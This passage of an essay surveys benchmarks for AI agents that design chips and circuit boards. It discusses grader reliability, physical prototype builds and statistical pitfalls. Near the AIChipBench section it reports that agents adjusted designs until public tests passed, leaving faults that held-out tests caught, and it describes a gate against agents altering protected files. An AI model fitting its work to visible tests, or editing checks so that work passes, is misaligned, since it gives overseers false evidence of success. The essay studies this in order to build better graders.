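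The error analysis remains more useful than the scores. Guo and colleagues labelled the errors in failed answers from three models, sometimes giving one answer several labels. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36% of the labels were for breaking a stated constraint and 31% were for missing engineering knowledge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, each category made up 32%. Arithmetic mistakes made up at most 9% of the labels for any of the three models.

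The broken constraints fit the argument about trade-offs, although a model can also break a constraint by forgetting it. The knowledge errors are a problem for that argument, because a narrow question could have revealed the same missing fact or principle with much less work.

### IC-Atlas, from specification to layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) covers only chips but takes their design much further, with 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks that run from a specification to a physical layout. In a digital task, the agent chooses the microarchitecture, meaning how the circuit organises its work, such as whether to use one fast multiplier or several slow ones. In an analogue task, it chooses the topology (which kinds of device connect to which) and the size of each device. In both, it also decides how to carry out the steps that lead to the layout.

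Evaluators independent of the agent then run functional tests and physical checks on the submitted files. For digital circuits, they also analyse timing and power after layout, when the real wire lengths are known. For analogue circuits, they extract the parasitics (unwanted resistance and capacitance added by the layout) and include them in a simulation of the circuit.

A small example shows why that last check matters. A simple amplifier stage with output resistance R and capacitance C works up to a frequency of roughly

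f = 1 / (2πRC).

With 10 kilohms and 100 femtofarads, f is 159 MHz, so the schematic meets a 150 MHz requirement. If the wires in the layout add another 50 femtofarads, f drops to 106 MHz and the circuit fails. The agent can shorten the wires, or go back and enlarge the transistors, which lowers the resistance but adds capacitance and uses more power. An agent graded only on its schematic would not encounter this problem.

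*IC-Atlas* scores two things. One is the quality of the design that the agent finally delivers, measured relative to a baseline. The other, Optimization Trajectory Quality (OTQ), measures how efficiently the agent improved the design along the way. Wong defines it as the best verified quality so far, integrated over the normalised computing work and then discounted by the share of past checkpoints that passed. The simplest formula that fits this description is

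OTQ = r × ∫₀¹ Q(w) dw,

where w is the fraction of the computing work done, Q(w) is the quality of the best valid design found by then, and r is the share of checkpoints that passed.

Suppose one agent has no valid design for the first quarter of its run, then finds one of quality 1.2 and never improves on it. The integral is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. If 80% of its checkpoints pass, its OTQ is 0.72. An agent that finds the same design three quarters of the way through, with the same pass rate, gets 0.24. If only 40% of the first agent's checkpoints had passed, its OTQ would be 0.36.

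OTQ can't replace the score for the delivered design. Q(w) keeps the best design found so far, so the integral doesn't fall when an agent later breaks that design. An agent could therefore have a respectable OTQ and submit a chip that doesn't work. The discount can also be unfair to an agent that tries risky changes, keeps a safe copy and submits the best version. That agent will fail many checkpoints, but its customer gets just as good a chip. Whether agents should be rewarded for avoiding such failures depends on the consequences of a failed experiment.

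Across 396 runs by six agents, 25.0% of the final digital submissions and 35.2% of the analogue ones qualified. The figures are consistent with each agent attempting every task twice, which would make 72 successes in 288 digital runs and 38 in 108 analogue runs. The gap is weak evidence that analogue design is easier for agents, because there were only nine analogue tasks. Each accounts for 12 runs, or 11 percentage points of the analogue rate, so replacing one easy task with an impossible one could erase the gap.

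### Why the chips failed

Wong attributes the failures to difficulty accounting for interactions between design stages, keeping valid designs and earlier improvements, and repairing faults the agent had already diagnosed. This explanation is plausible, since the amplifier shows how a good decision at one stage can fail at the next, and each attempt to improve a working chip can also break it. Agents had good reason to keep making changes, because in successful runs they made large gains by refining both the architecture and the physical design.

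The pass rates don't establish any of this, though. Four independent stages, each with a 71% chance of success, would also give an overall pass rate of 25%. The same ambiguity applies to the 20 decisions on a board. To test whether interactions matter, an experimenter could have the agent do the later stages twice, once from its own earlier work and once from a verified design by someone else. If the agent did much better with the verified design, even when its own had passed every check up to that point, hidden problems in its earlier work would be a likely cause.

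The results of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* give a reason for caution about the case for whole-product tasks. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), another analogue benchmark, describes the bench's analogue tasks as netlist design, so the agents never reach a layout. Most unsuccessful submissions broke no recorded rule for a legal circuit but failed the electrical tests, so agents can evidently fail at analogue design before layout. The trade-offs in these tasks are between requirements such as speed and power within one stage, and a single-stage task is enough to test them.

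The claim about lost designs is easier to test, because a checkpoint either passed or it didn't. The final success rate is a product:

share delivered = share that ever had a valid design × share of those that kept one.

A 25% success rate could mean that half of the runs found a valid design and half of those lost it, or that 26% found one and nearly all kept it. A short program that saved every valid design and submitted the best one would double the success rate in the first case but barely change it in the second. The final pass rates fit both cases, so telling them apart takes a record like the checkpoint history behind OTQ.

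The speed track of *AIChipBench* separates correctness from improvement more clearly. Every agent starts with a correct design, so any incorrect submission is one the agent broke. Wang and colleagues report the share of designs that stayed correct separately from the share that improved.

If lost designs turn out to be common, they will be weak evidence of how much agents know about chip design. Keeping a copy of the last working version is good practice in any engineering job, and the harness can do it automatically. An agent that fails because it kept no backup may still know a great deal about chips. Interactions between stages are a better test of that knowledge, because predicting how a wire will affect an amplifier requires an understanding of electronics.

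### Starting earlier, or from finished parts

Build-A-Chip-Bench, which Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026, starts even earlier in the design process than IC-Atlas. *AnalogLayoutWorld* classes it as "workload-to-GDS" design, where the workload is the computation the chip is supposed to run and GDS is a file format for finished layouts. The agent has to work out what kind of chip would suit the workload, which a specification would usually have settled.

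The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said that the benchmark is harder than existing ones because it covers the complete design flow. He may well be right, but a low score alone can't confirm his explanation. Each stage could be hard on its own, or the pass mark could be strict. ChipAgents sells chip-design automation, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge these agents.

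Alvanaki, Lee and Carloni (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *SLDB*, a benchmark for systems-on-chip, which combine a processor, memory and specialised units on one piece of silicon. They argue that pass rates for single components look promising but don't measure the timing, communication and interfaces that a real system depends on. They built ten complete systems, each with a processor, a memory, a peripherals block and one accelerator, a unit that does a particular job such as encryption or image filtering. Users can recombine these parts into a very large number of other systems.

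The accelerators came from earlier published collections, and Alvanaki and colleagues assumed that they were correct. Connecting them to the rest of the chip requires a wrapper, a layer of RTL that translates between the accelerator's signals and the chip's internal network, and a driver that lets software control the accelerator. For an encryption unit, the wrapper has to accept the settings, fetch the data from memory, start the unit at the right moment and write the result back. If the wrapper fetched the data correctly but started the unit one clock cycle too early, the output could be wrong even though the accelerator itself was correct.

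In their case study, Alvanaki and colleagues checked those four steps separately to locate errors within the integration work. They did not ask models to design a full system, because they judged the models of 2025 inadequate for it without further help. *SLDB* is therefore a whole-product benchmark mainly in its materials, and the case study is closer to a single-stage test of integration. That test is useful because a broken component can't explain a system's failure.

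This supports the case for small tasks, since at least some interactions between parts survive when a benchmark isolates them carefully. But *SLDB* can't test whether a model would have chosen a different accelerator or changed its design to make the parts easier to join, because the parts are fixed and the trade-offs between them are therefore mostly fixed too.

### What a mixture can measure

A whole-product task tests many abilities at once. To succeed at IC-Atlas, an agent must understand the specification, know electronics, operate the design tools, manage its files and use its computing time sensibly. The score is therefore a poor measure of any one of these abilities, and it doesn't clearly show what a model has learned about transistors.

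Whole-product tasks test engineering knowledge together with the other skills needed to finish a design, and employers need that mixture. A company that hands a chip to an agent wants to know how often it will get back a chip that works. It gains little from an agent that understands amplifiers but fails to save the good version of its design. Since nobody can reliably calculate the whole-product score from scores on the separate design stages, the company has to measure it directly. Ghose and colleagues lend this some support. They conclude from the limits of existing systems that the remaining obstacles to automating the research and development of chip-design software lie mainly in evaluation, coordination, memory and verification. A benchmark that tested only the model's knowledge would leave out most of what they think is still missing.

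The reply is convincing only if the benchmark's mix of tasks resembles the employer's. A firm that makes only analogue chips should care about the nine analogue tasks in IC-Atlas and ignore the other 24. Firms also divide chip design among specialists, and many will want an agent to work alongside those specialists, with an engineer checking the result at each stage. Downing (*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026) reports that the three big suppliers of design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now promote autonomous engineers, though they define "autonomous" differently. This suggests what the suppliers hope to sell, but their customers may not want to hand over the whole job. For those who don't, a score for unaided work from specification to layout could be quite misleading.

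A task's usefulness to employers also doesn't show researchers what a model knows about transistors. Experiments on the whole task help more with that question than the total score does. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* compares its results with scores on programming benchmarks and finds that the two are correlated, but programming scores leave much of the difference between agents unexplained. The analogue tasks therefore probably measure something besides general skill with code, though it could be persistence or the harness as easily as knowledge of circuits.

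The benchmark's designers also varied the time allowed, the reasoning effort, the harness and the design knowledge supplied to the agent. This is a promising way to separate the factors that affect performance while keeping the task whole. If an agent starts passing when it receives a page of design advice, it probably lacked that knowledge or failed to recall it. If it passes only with a different harness, the model may already have known enough.

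## The case for building and testing the physical device

*EDA Bench* and IC-Atlas both grade files, sometimes by simulating a board or analysing a chip's layout, but nobody makes the board or the chip. On a stricter view, a design hasn't been tested until someone has built it and switched it on. The Siemens survey gives this view some support, since few of its respondents' chips were ready for production when they first came back from the factory.

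### Between the file and the object

Christian Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, argues that the interface between the digital and physical worlds is "lossy", meaning that information is lost in crossing it. Making an object that matches its file is hard, and so is getting measurements of the object back into a computer. Keil expects AI models to surpass human hardware designers soon, perhaps very soon, but thinks a great deal of work will remain after that. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with a financial interest in what people believe will stay difficult and valuable.

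Even ready-made parts cause trouble, because someone has to find parts that work together and then get hold of them. Keil retells a story from 2006, when SpaceX had to delay a rocket engine test because of a single capacitor. The nearest one in stock was about 6,000 miles from the launch site. Custom parts are harder still. After an engineer designs a metal bracket, a machinist still has to choose the block of metal, how to hold it, the tools and the cutting strategy, and these choices make the finished parts vary.

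The variations can then add up. Suppose five parts stack inside a case with 0.3 millimetres to spare, and each part may be up to 0.1 millimetres too thick. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual estimate of the total is

√(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 mm,

so the lid nearly always closes. But if one 3D printer makes all five parts and lays down slightly too much plastic every time, the total can reach 0.5 millimetres and the lid won't close. Each part still matches its drawing, and the design file shows the same 0.3 millimetres of room in both cases.

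A careful designer could have left a bigger gap without building anything, and engineers have software for analysing tolerances, so this example doesn't prove that a physical build is necessary. Building matters most for problems nobody thought to model in software.

Keil also runs a small benchmark, LuxoBench, which asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and SpaceXSI's Grok 4.6 to help build an interactive desktop lamp. Keil concluded from this and other people's experiments that models on their own weren't quite ready for serious hardware engineering, but listed LuxoBench among the benchmarks on which they are steadily improving.

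A lamp is a sensible choice because it needs a body, a circuit and probably a program, and anyone can see whether it lights up, but it is only one product. The result also depends on who builds it. By Keil's own account, a first drone took eight months and caught fire along the way, so a professional might build a better lamp from the same instructions.

### Anthropic's three devices

Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes the best-known physical trial so far, in which Claude Fable 5.2 designed three devices: a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. Anthropic worked on them with Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and manufactures circuit boards.

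*Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026), a news report, gives the fullest account of the speakerphone request. The devices are unrelated to the Higgs field in physics. The request was for a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C, has microphones and a speaker, supports Bluetooth and uses a PCB antenna, made from the board's own copper. From this, Claude wrote the specifications, drew the schematics, placed the components, routed the copper, designed a 3D-printable case, wrote the firmware (the program that runs on the device) and prepared a parts list. Human engineers then assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware under Claude's direction.

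That is more of the job than *EDA Bench* covers, and its parts affect each other. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude moved some of the speakerphone's signals to different pins on a chip, which relieved a crowded area of the board and freed some space. Such a change works only if the firmware also uses the new pins.

On the hub, Claude routed the USB and Ethernet connections first, one pair of tracks at a time, and later redrew paths that crossed. Fast connections like these have strict requirements for length and spacing, so it makes sense to route them first. Earlier Claude models often put supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes faced connectors the wrong way.

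The antenna shows what a build can add to all this. A simple one, a quarter of a wavelength long, works best at a frequency of roughly

f = c / (4L√ε),

where c is the speed of light, L is the length of the copper and ε measures how much the surrounding material slows the wave. Bluetooth uses frequencies from 2.40 to 2.48 GHz, so a designer might choose L to make f equal to 2.44. If the plastic case then raises ε by 10%, f drops to about 2.33 GHz, which is below the band. The speakerphone might still connect, but over a shorter distance. An electromagnetic simulation could predict the shift if someone included the case in it. A simulation of the circuit alone would miss it, and so would the ordinary design checks. (The 10% is invented, and nothing suggests that Claude's antenna had this problem.)

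Anthropic reports that all three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. This is a strong result for devices with this many parts, since professional teams often expect to revise a first board. But the claim covers only the circuits as built. The designs may have been revised any number of times before manufacture, and the firmware or case may have been corrected later.

Rhodes reports that the speakerphone has worked through weeks of use, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how the devices will hold up over longer periods or whether they would pass commercial certification. Certification is a hurdle for a product with a radio because a speakerphone can work perfectly for its owner and still interfere with other equipment.

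The company that developed the model ran this trial with Diode, which was not an outside tester because it had earlier helped train Claude on simple electronics tasks, such as reading a datasheet and working out which other parts a chip needs. Engineers from both companies described that work in *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (Asnaghi, Khazan and colleagues). The report may still be accurate, but both companies benefit from a success and they chose the devices.

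Three devices are also too few to establish a success rate. A model whose designs worked only half the time would still get all three right in one trial out of eight. The prototypes don't show how much better Fable 5.2 is than its predecessors either, since nobody built the same three devices from an older model's designs. For a comparison, EconoTimes cites PCB Gym, an internal software test of placing parts and routing boards, on which Fable 5.2 scored 69% and Fable 5 scored 25%. PCB Gym measured progress on separate design steps, and the physical builds showed that those steps could together produce a working device.

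### A synthesiser module built at home

An independent build soon followed. *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes a module for a modular synthesiser, an instrument that its owner assembles from separate units in a rack. Svensson asked for a unit that could play several notes at once, with a display, a filter, reverb and, if possible, a width of about 6 centimetres. The parts had to be available so that a factory could in principle make the unit.

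After some back and forth, Claude produced the design, the software and pictures of the finished module in about half an hour of work. Svensson's earlier, simpler boards had each taken several evenings. Claude also found the parts from four suppliers and wrote a step-by-step soldering guide. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs, but the module worked when it was powered up.

The build still turned up some faults, of quite different kinds:

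- When the parts arrived, Svensson measured them in case their documents had left something out. The measurements led to a small revision of the board before Svensson ordered it.
- The knobs are very close together, and Svensson calls the ergonomics "terrible". They matter less here because Svensson plans to set the controls once and leave them.
- A resistor blew during an early test because Svensson's multimeter was on the wrong setting.

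The measurements are the best evidence here for building the physical device, because a simulator that relies on a part's documents will lack any dimension those documents leave out. But it was Svensson who decided to measure the parts. An agent working alone might have sent the original board to the factory, and the module might not have worked the first time.

The crowded knobs are weaker evidence for physical testing. Svensson noticed them in the design and went ahead anyway, so a program that checked knob spacing could have found the problem if somebody had written one. The blown resistor was not a design fault.

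Svensson points out that the project was also fairly easy. A ready-made computer module, the Daisy Seed3, provides most of the functions, and the new board mainly supplies it with power and connects the controls and outputs. Svensson wonders how Claude would manage an analogue module with no software in it. People are also more likely to write about a board that works than about one that doesn't.

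### What a build costs

Svensson spent about $200, and the boards took about a week to arrive. The whole project took at most 20 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement and Svensson's post. This is cheap and quick for hardware, but not for a benchmark. The 417 chip repairs in the benchmark by Cui and colleagues cost at most about $755 in total. At Svensson's price, 417 physical builds would cost about $83,000, not including soldering labor. The comparison is a little unfair because repairing a bug is a much smaller job than designing a product, but better tasks wouldn't lower the price of the parts.

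Building and testing the physical device is almost never practical for chips, because manufacturing one usually takes months and costs far more than making a board. The proposal therefore applies mainly to boards and other small devices.

The slow part of the process can't easily be automated either. Claude needed half an hour for the synthesiser, and nearly everything after that was shipping and human labour. An experimenter could order 50 different designs at once without waiting longer than for one, but someone would still have to assemble and test them all. If each agent gets only one or two attempts, luck can decide which one does best.

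Manufacturing faults make the results harder to read. Suppose a board has 200 soldered joints and each has a 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance that all of them are good is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82,

so about 18% of boards would fail even if the design were perfect. With a single dead board on the bench, it may take an expert hours to work out whether the agent or the soldering iron was to blame.

Building extra copies helps distinguish design faults from bad solder joints. The factory that Svensson used makes at least five boards per order. If random bad joints were the only problem, all five would fail about once in 5,000 orders, so five dead boards are strong evidence of a design fault or a mistake repeated in every copy, such as a wrong part. Someone has to solder all five to find out, though. Five copies of one design are still only one attempt by the agent, so they make the verdict on that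 design more reliable but don't show how often the agent succeeds.

Human help is probably the hardest problem to deal with, because it is difficult even to measure. An experienced engineer following an agent's instructions may notice a diode drawn backwards and turn it round. The agent then gets credit for a working device unless the engineer records the correction. A beginner following the same instructions might build a device that doesn't work.

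Some of the help may come before the agent starts. Nasheed Ur Rehman, writing for Diode about its earlier work with Anthropic, describes the aim as giving a general-purpose model the right tooling and guardrails. This is a sensible way to get working boards, but it makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the tooling's. If the tooling includes circuits that engineers have already proven, a working board shows that the model can choose and connect them, but not that it could have designed them.

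An experimenter could limit the problem by having the builder follow the instructions literally and log every departure from them. An expert and a beginner could also build from the same files, and the difference between their results would give a rough idea of how much the expert was contributing. But using two builders doubles the labour, and a builder who follows the instructions literally will sometimes have to destroy a board that could have been saved by using judgment.

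### Checking the simulator with a few builds

People who prefer simulation reasonably reply that a benchmark can score every design in software and build only a small random sample to find out how far to trust the scores.

Say that a simulator passes a share P of the designs. If a is the share of passed designs that work when built, and b is the share of failed designs that work anyway, then

real success rate = P × a + (1 − P) × b.

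Suppose the simulator passes 100 of 200 designs, and the experimenters build ten that passed and ten that failed. If eight of the passes work and one of the failures does, the estimated real success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. At Svensson's price, these 20 builds would cost $4,000, while building all 200 designs would cost $40,000.

Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so a sample this small can't separate two agents with similar scores. But it can expose a bad simulator. If only two of the ten designs had worked, the other 90 simulator passes couldn't be trusted. Building the designs that failed in simulation is also worth the money, because a simulator may reject good designs that its developers didn't expect.

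The sample should include designs from every agent in the comparison. One agent might consistently leave generous gaps and choose parts that are easy to buy, while another leaves only the room the simulator requires. Their designs could get the same score in software but very different results when built and tested. For the same reason, the experimenters would need to build a new sample for each new model, especially if its developers trained it against that simulator.

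Building the devices can also improve the simulation used to score designs. If a plastic case shifts an antenna out of its band, the benchmark's designers can add the case to the simulation and rescore every earlier design without ordering more boards. Wear, user comfort and missing documentation are harder to simulate, and the only good way to test for them may be to give the device to someone and see how it works over time.

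## Can a grader tell a working design from one that only looks right?

Few benchmarks build the products that agents design, so most whole-product scores depend on a program that reads the design files and checks whether the product would work. This grader can pass a faulty design or reject a working one, and either mistake is hard to spot in the final scores. If every agent scores 5%, the agents may be bad at design or the grader may be rejecting good boards, and someone has to test the grader to find out.

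### How EDA Bench builds its grader

*EDA Bench* saves a fixed copy of a public board as the reference design for each task, so later edits by the original engineers can't change the task. It held back five of 40 candidate boards because their licences were unclear or too restrictive about redistributing the files.

The benchmark's designers keep the grading files, including the reference design and a list of required behaviour, out of the agent's workspace. But they published these files so that outsiders could check the grading, and an agent with web search could in principle find them.

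The list of required behaviour, which the paper calls a contract, specifies what must happen at the board's external connectors. A level converter, for example, is a small board that lets a 3.3-volt chip send signals to a 5-volt one. An invented contract for it might require a 3.3-volt pulse at input A to produce a pulse of at least 4.5 volts at output B, with no short circuit between the supply and ground. The agent can use any circuit that meets these requirements.

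When an agent submits a board, the grader goes through seven steps:

1. It finds the KiCad project and reads it. An unreadable project scores zero.
2. It runs the electrical and manufacturing checks, ERC and DRC.
3. It extracts the connectors, pads and copper, and works out which pads the copper joins.
4. It matches the board's connectors to the ones in the contract.
5. It sets up simulated signals and measuring points at those connectors.
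6. It simulates the circuit, takes the measurements and looks for severe faults.
7. It returns a score between 0 and 1, with a record of what went wrong.

The third step is there because a schematic can show a connection that the copper never makes. The shape of the copper also affects the signal. A trace of length L, width w and thickness t has a resistance of

R = ρL / (wt),

where ρ is the resistivity of copper. A 5-centimetre trace in ordinary 35-micrometre copper has a resistance of about 0.12 ohms if it is 0.2 millimetres wide, and about 2.5 ohms if it is 0.01 millimetres wide. At half an amp, the first loses 0.06 volts and the second loses 1.2. An ordinary board factory couldn't make the thin one anyway, and the grader limits the score of boards with implausibly thin traces.

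Such limits, or caps, apply to every severe fault. Suppose the level converter earns an average of 0.8 for its connectors, copper, simulated behaviour and converter circuit, but one required output pad connects to nothing. If the cap for that fault is 0.2 (an invented figure), then

score = min(0.8, 0.2) = 0.2.

The overall score S averages the task scores, with these weights for difficulty:

| Difficulty | Typical boards | Number | Weight of each |
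|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | Small connector boards | 2 | 1 |
| Easy | Level converters, simple USB boards | 5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | Battery and power boards, small controllers | 4 | 2 |
| Hard | Camera and computer adapters | 12 | 3 |
| Very hard | Dense boards mixing analogue and digital circuits | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme | Large boards that carry a whole computer module | 5 | 5 |

The weights add up to 106.5, so one perfect board adds 0.9 percentage points at the lowest level and 4.7 at the highest.

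### Boards with known answers

*EDA Bench* checks its grader on each task with two control submissions (the paper calls them canaries), one known to be good and one known to be bad. The good one is the reference design, which must score 1.0. The bad one is the same board without its active circuitry, such as the converter chip, or without its external connections if it has no active parts. All 35 reference designs scored 1.0, and none of the 35 broken boards scored above 0.15.

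The designers also made 162 boards with smaller faults, such as an unconnected pad, a signal shorted to ground or a missing board outline, and report that the grader handled them correctly. They checked a few harmless changes too. Renaming the connectors on a USB-C board left its score at 1.0, and a reasonable change to its trace widths kept the score at 0.85 or higher.

These controls show that the grader doesn't just reward files for existing. Most of the faults are crude, though, and any engineer would know that a level converter doesn't work without its converter chip. The designers had also written tests for two subtler faults, swapped connector pins and chips cut off from their power supply, but had not yet run them across the whole benchmark. Wrong pin connections were one of the most common faults in the agents' boards.

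The good controls leave a larger gap because they are all either the boards that the tasks came from or small edits of one of them. The grader accepts the original engineers' solution, but it could still reject a working board that solves the problem in another way. A better test would be to have several engineers design boards from the prompt alone, build them, and see whether the grader passes the ones that work. That would be expensive. If Svensson's synthesiser module is any guide, each board would cost around $200 and involve a week's wait.

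### Readable projects, broken boards

In May 2026, *EDA Bench* published scores for six combinations of model and harness, all with web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort produced a readable KiCad project for every task but scored 2.79%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Readable projects (of 35) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 31 | 1.24% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 35 | 2.79% |
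| GPT-5.5, high | 11 | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 21 | 4.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 1 | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0 | 0% |

Each combination ran only once, so the order of the middle rows means little. But a readable file is clearly a poor sign that the board works. Gemini's only readable project earned about 0.3 marks out of 1, while GPT-5.5 at medium effort earned a total of about 1.1 marks across its 35 projects.

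The best agent earned about 1.75 marks out of 35. The paper's averages for three difficulty levels imply totals of about 0.55 marks on the four medium boards, 0.85 on the 12 hard ones and 0.35 on the other 19. Each total is below 1, so no board earned full marks. A board without its active circuitry can score up to 0.15, so the agent could have scored 4.58% overall without producing a single working board.

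The commonest faults in this agent's readable projects were:

- pins that belong to one connection but sit on separate pieces of copper
- required connector pads that connect to nothing
- connector pins that carry the wrong signals
- missing or unconnected circuitry for the board's main function
- missing or badly shaped pairs of traces for fast signals
- chips without proper power connections

GPT-5.5 at medium effort made many of the same mistakes and also produced short circuits between traces. Failed boards often had a plausibly labelled connector with a required pad left unconnected, and such a board can look finished in a picture.

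The grader probably identified most of these faults correctly. But the best agent earned only about 0.1 marks in total on the seven easiest boards, a lower average than on the hard boards. This is strange, because a USB-C breakout is little more than a connector wired to a row of pins, and should be easier to design than a camera adapter. The agent may have made silly mistakes, or the grader may have failed to recognise working boards whose connectors were arranged differently from the reference. The benchmark's designers have published the agents' projects, so an engineer could find out by inspecting the seven boards.

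Checks of this kind have exposed faults in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of the audited answers had failed because of a grading error, a wrong reference solution or an unclear question. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections. Part of that rise may have come from dropping flawed questions, and physics answers are easier to recheck than circuit boards. Still, a very low score is a reason to examine the grader as well as the agent.

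No newer scores seem to have appeared. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives *EDA Bench*'s best result as 4.58%. That result came from models that are now out of date, so it is better evidence about the grader than about what agents can do today.

### A fault that appears four steps late

Measuring only at the connectors lets agents choose their own circuits, but it can miss an internal fault that hasn't yet affected the output. Wang and colleagues built *AIChipBench*, released in November 2026, to address this problem.

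Its agents design hardware to run a language model. At each step, the hardware reads a token (a word or part of a word), scores every possible next token, and stores some results for later steps. The 12 correctness tasks cover seven versions of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Some tasks supply a working accelerator for the agent to adapt, while others supply little more than the interfaces and some arithmetic components, leaving the agent to write the rest. The reference designs range from 6,843 to 31,884 lines of RTL.

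The specification is unusually exact because a reference program settles every rounding decision, so each output and each stored number has one correct value. The grader checks both against the reference at every transaction, which is when one part of the hardware accepts a piece of data from another.

Wang and colleagues made a small faulty design to show why the stored numbers matter. Its cache, a memory that keeps results for later steps, should save each result once, when the next module accepts it. Instead, the cache saves the result whenever it is available. If the next module is busy for a few clock cycles, it saves the same result again.

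At transaction 2, the cache should hold two entries, but it holds four. The output is still right because nothing has used the extra entries yet. At transaction 5, the scores for the four possible tokens should be 13, 12, −6 and −6, but the hardware produces 12, 12, −6 and −5. The first two tokens now tie, and the hardware still happens to choose the first, which is correct. It doesn't choose a wrong token until transaction 6.

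A grader that compared only the chosen tokens for five transactions would pass this design. Comparing the scores as well would catch the fault at transaction 5, and comparing the stored numbers would catch it at transaction 2. The full repair is one line of code that makes the cache wait until the next module has accepted the result.

Wang and colleagues also tried a partial repair that protected only the data in the cache. With this repair, every output in the test was correct, but some of the stored information was still wrong. Someone who cares only about external behaviour could reasonably call this a pass, but a later step or a reset could expose the error.

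Few hardware benchmarks could copy this method completely. Wang and colleagues can compare stored numbers because their specification fixes those numbers but lets the agent decide how many clock cycles the work takes. For the sensor board, the agent chooses the circuit, so no single voltage is correct at each point inside it, and a grader that required the reference design's internal voltages would reject good boards.

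An *AIChipBench* design must pass five gates:

- The agent hasn't changed any protected files.
- The design passes all the public tests again on a clean copy.
- It passes held-out tests, which the agent never sees.
- Synthesis software can turn it into a circuit.
- It passes short safety checks on its controller (in all but the two smallest tasks).

The result is a product,

Y = I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅,

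in which each I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One failure makes Y zero, so there is no partial credit.

The held-out tests use new model weights and token sequences. They also start with a partly filled cache, reset the hardware mid-operation, and delay memory responses. The cache fault shows why delays are worth testing, since it is harmless unless the next module is busy.

### Designs that passed and then failed

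The held-out tests caught 115 of the 148 designs that passed every public test but failed at a later gate. A benchmark that relied on the public tests would have counted all 148 as successes. This can happen without cheating, because the agents spent hours changing their designs until the public tests stopped failing, which removes only the faults those tests can detect.

Wang and colleagues then took 69 designs that had passed all five gates, drawn from three of the target models, and ran each on 32 new token sequences. Forty-five failed at least one sequence within the 32 steps that the original tests had required. The reference designs made no errors.

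This sounds worse than it is in one respect. Most of the 45 designs worked most of the time, and 2,123 of the 2,208 sequences were correct, or about 96%. If every sequence had the same independent 3.85% chance of failing, the chance that a design would fail at least one of 32 would be

1 − 0.9615^32 ≈ 0.72.

The actual share was 65%, so the failures look much more like small faults spread across most of the designs than a few hopeless designs that slipped through. But even a small fault can make a chip unusable.

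The failures also depended on the test conditions. Each condition had 552 sequences:

| Condition | Failed sequences |
|---|---|
| Memory pauses | 29 |
| Reset after earlier work | 28 |
| Partly filled cache | 19 |
| New sequence only | 9 |

Each accepted design had already passed at least 232 held-out cases. If those cases had been as demanding as the new sequences, a design with a 3.85% failure rate would have passed them all only about once in 9,000 tries. The new sequences must have tested something that most of the earlier cases didn't. More cases of the old kind would probably have revealed few of these faults.

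In 17 of the 85 failed sequences, only the stored numbers were wrong, so an output test of the same length would have passed them. Wang and colleagues found more faults when they extended the sequences to 256 steps, where only 20 of the 69 designs got all eight of the ordinary new sequences right. The agents are not to blame for all of these failures, because their tests required only 32 steps. That requirement was too weak, since 32 tokens is roughly 25 English words and a person using the finished hardware would want longer answers.

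Wang and colleagues also tested the grader on known faults, as *EDA Bench* does, but their faults were subtler. They used 12 faulty designs while developing the grader and saved 48 others for a later test. The complete grader rejected all of the first 12 and 43 of the 48. The public tests alone caught three in each group. The grader also accepted every correct control, including repaired versions of the faulty designs.

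Missing five faults out of 48 is a good result, but its importance depends on how often agents succeed. Let r be the share of submitted designs that work and b the share of broken designs that the grader passes. If the grader accepts every working design, then

share of passes that work = r / (r + (1 − r)b).

If a grader passes 10% of broken designs (b = 10%) and half of the submissions work, about 91% of the passes are real. If only 5% of the submissions work, about 34% of the passes are real and the rest are grading errors. So the hardest benchmarks, on which almost everything fails, need the most accurate graders. The 10% is only a rough guide, because agents may make different mistakes from those Wang and colleagues planted.

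A program that skips most of the task can be another useful control for testing a grader. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example from outside hardware. An agent must fit curves to the peaks in light measurements of graphene and report a ratio that indicates defects. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that only read the heights of the peaks got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide describes added checks on the fitted values for each peak. Hardware benchmarks could test their graders with a board that had all the right connectors and labels but hardly any circuit.

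### Checking ranges, costs and paperwork

Even a careful simulation can miss faults if it gives every part its stated value, because real parts vary. *EEBench*, a benchmark from the developers of the board-design tool atopile, combines simulation with a constraint solver. The solver calculates with ranges of values and checks whether any values in those ranges would break a requirement.

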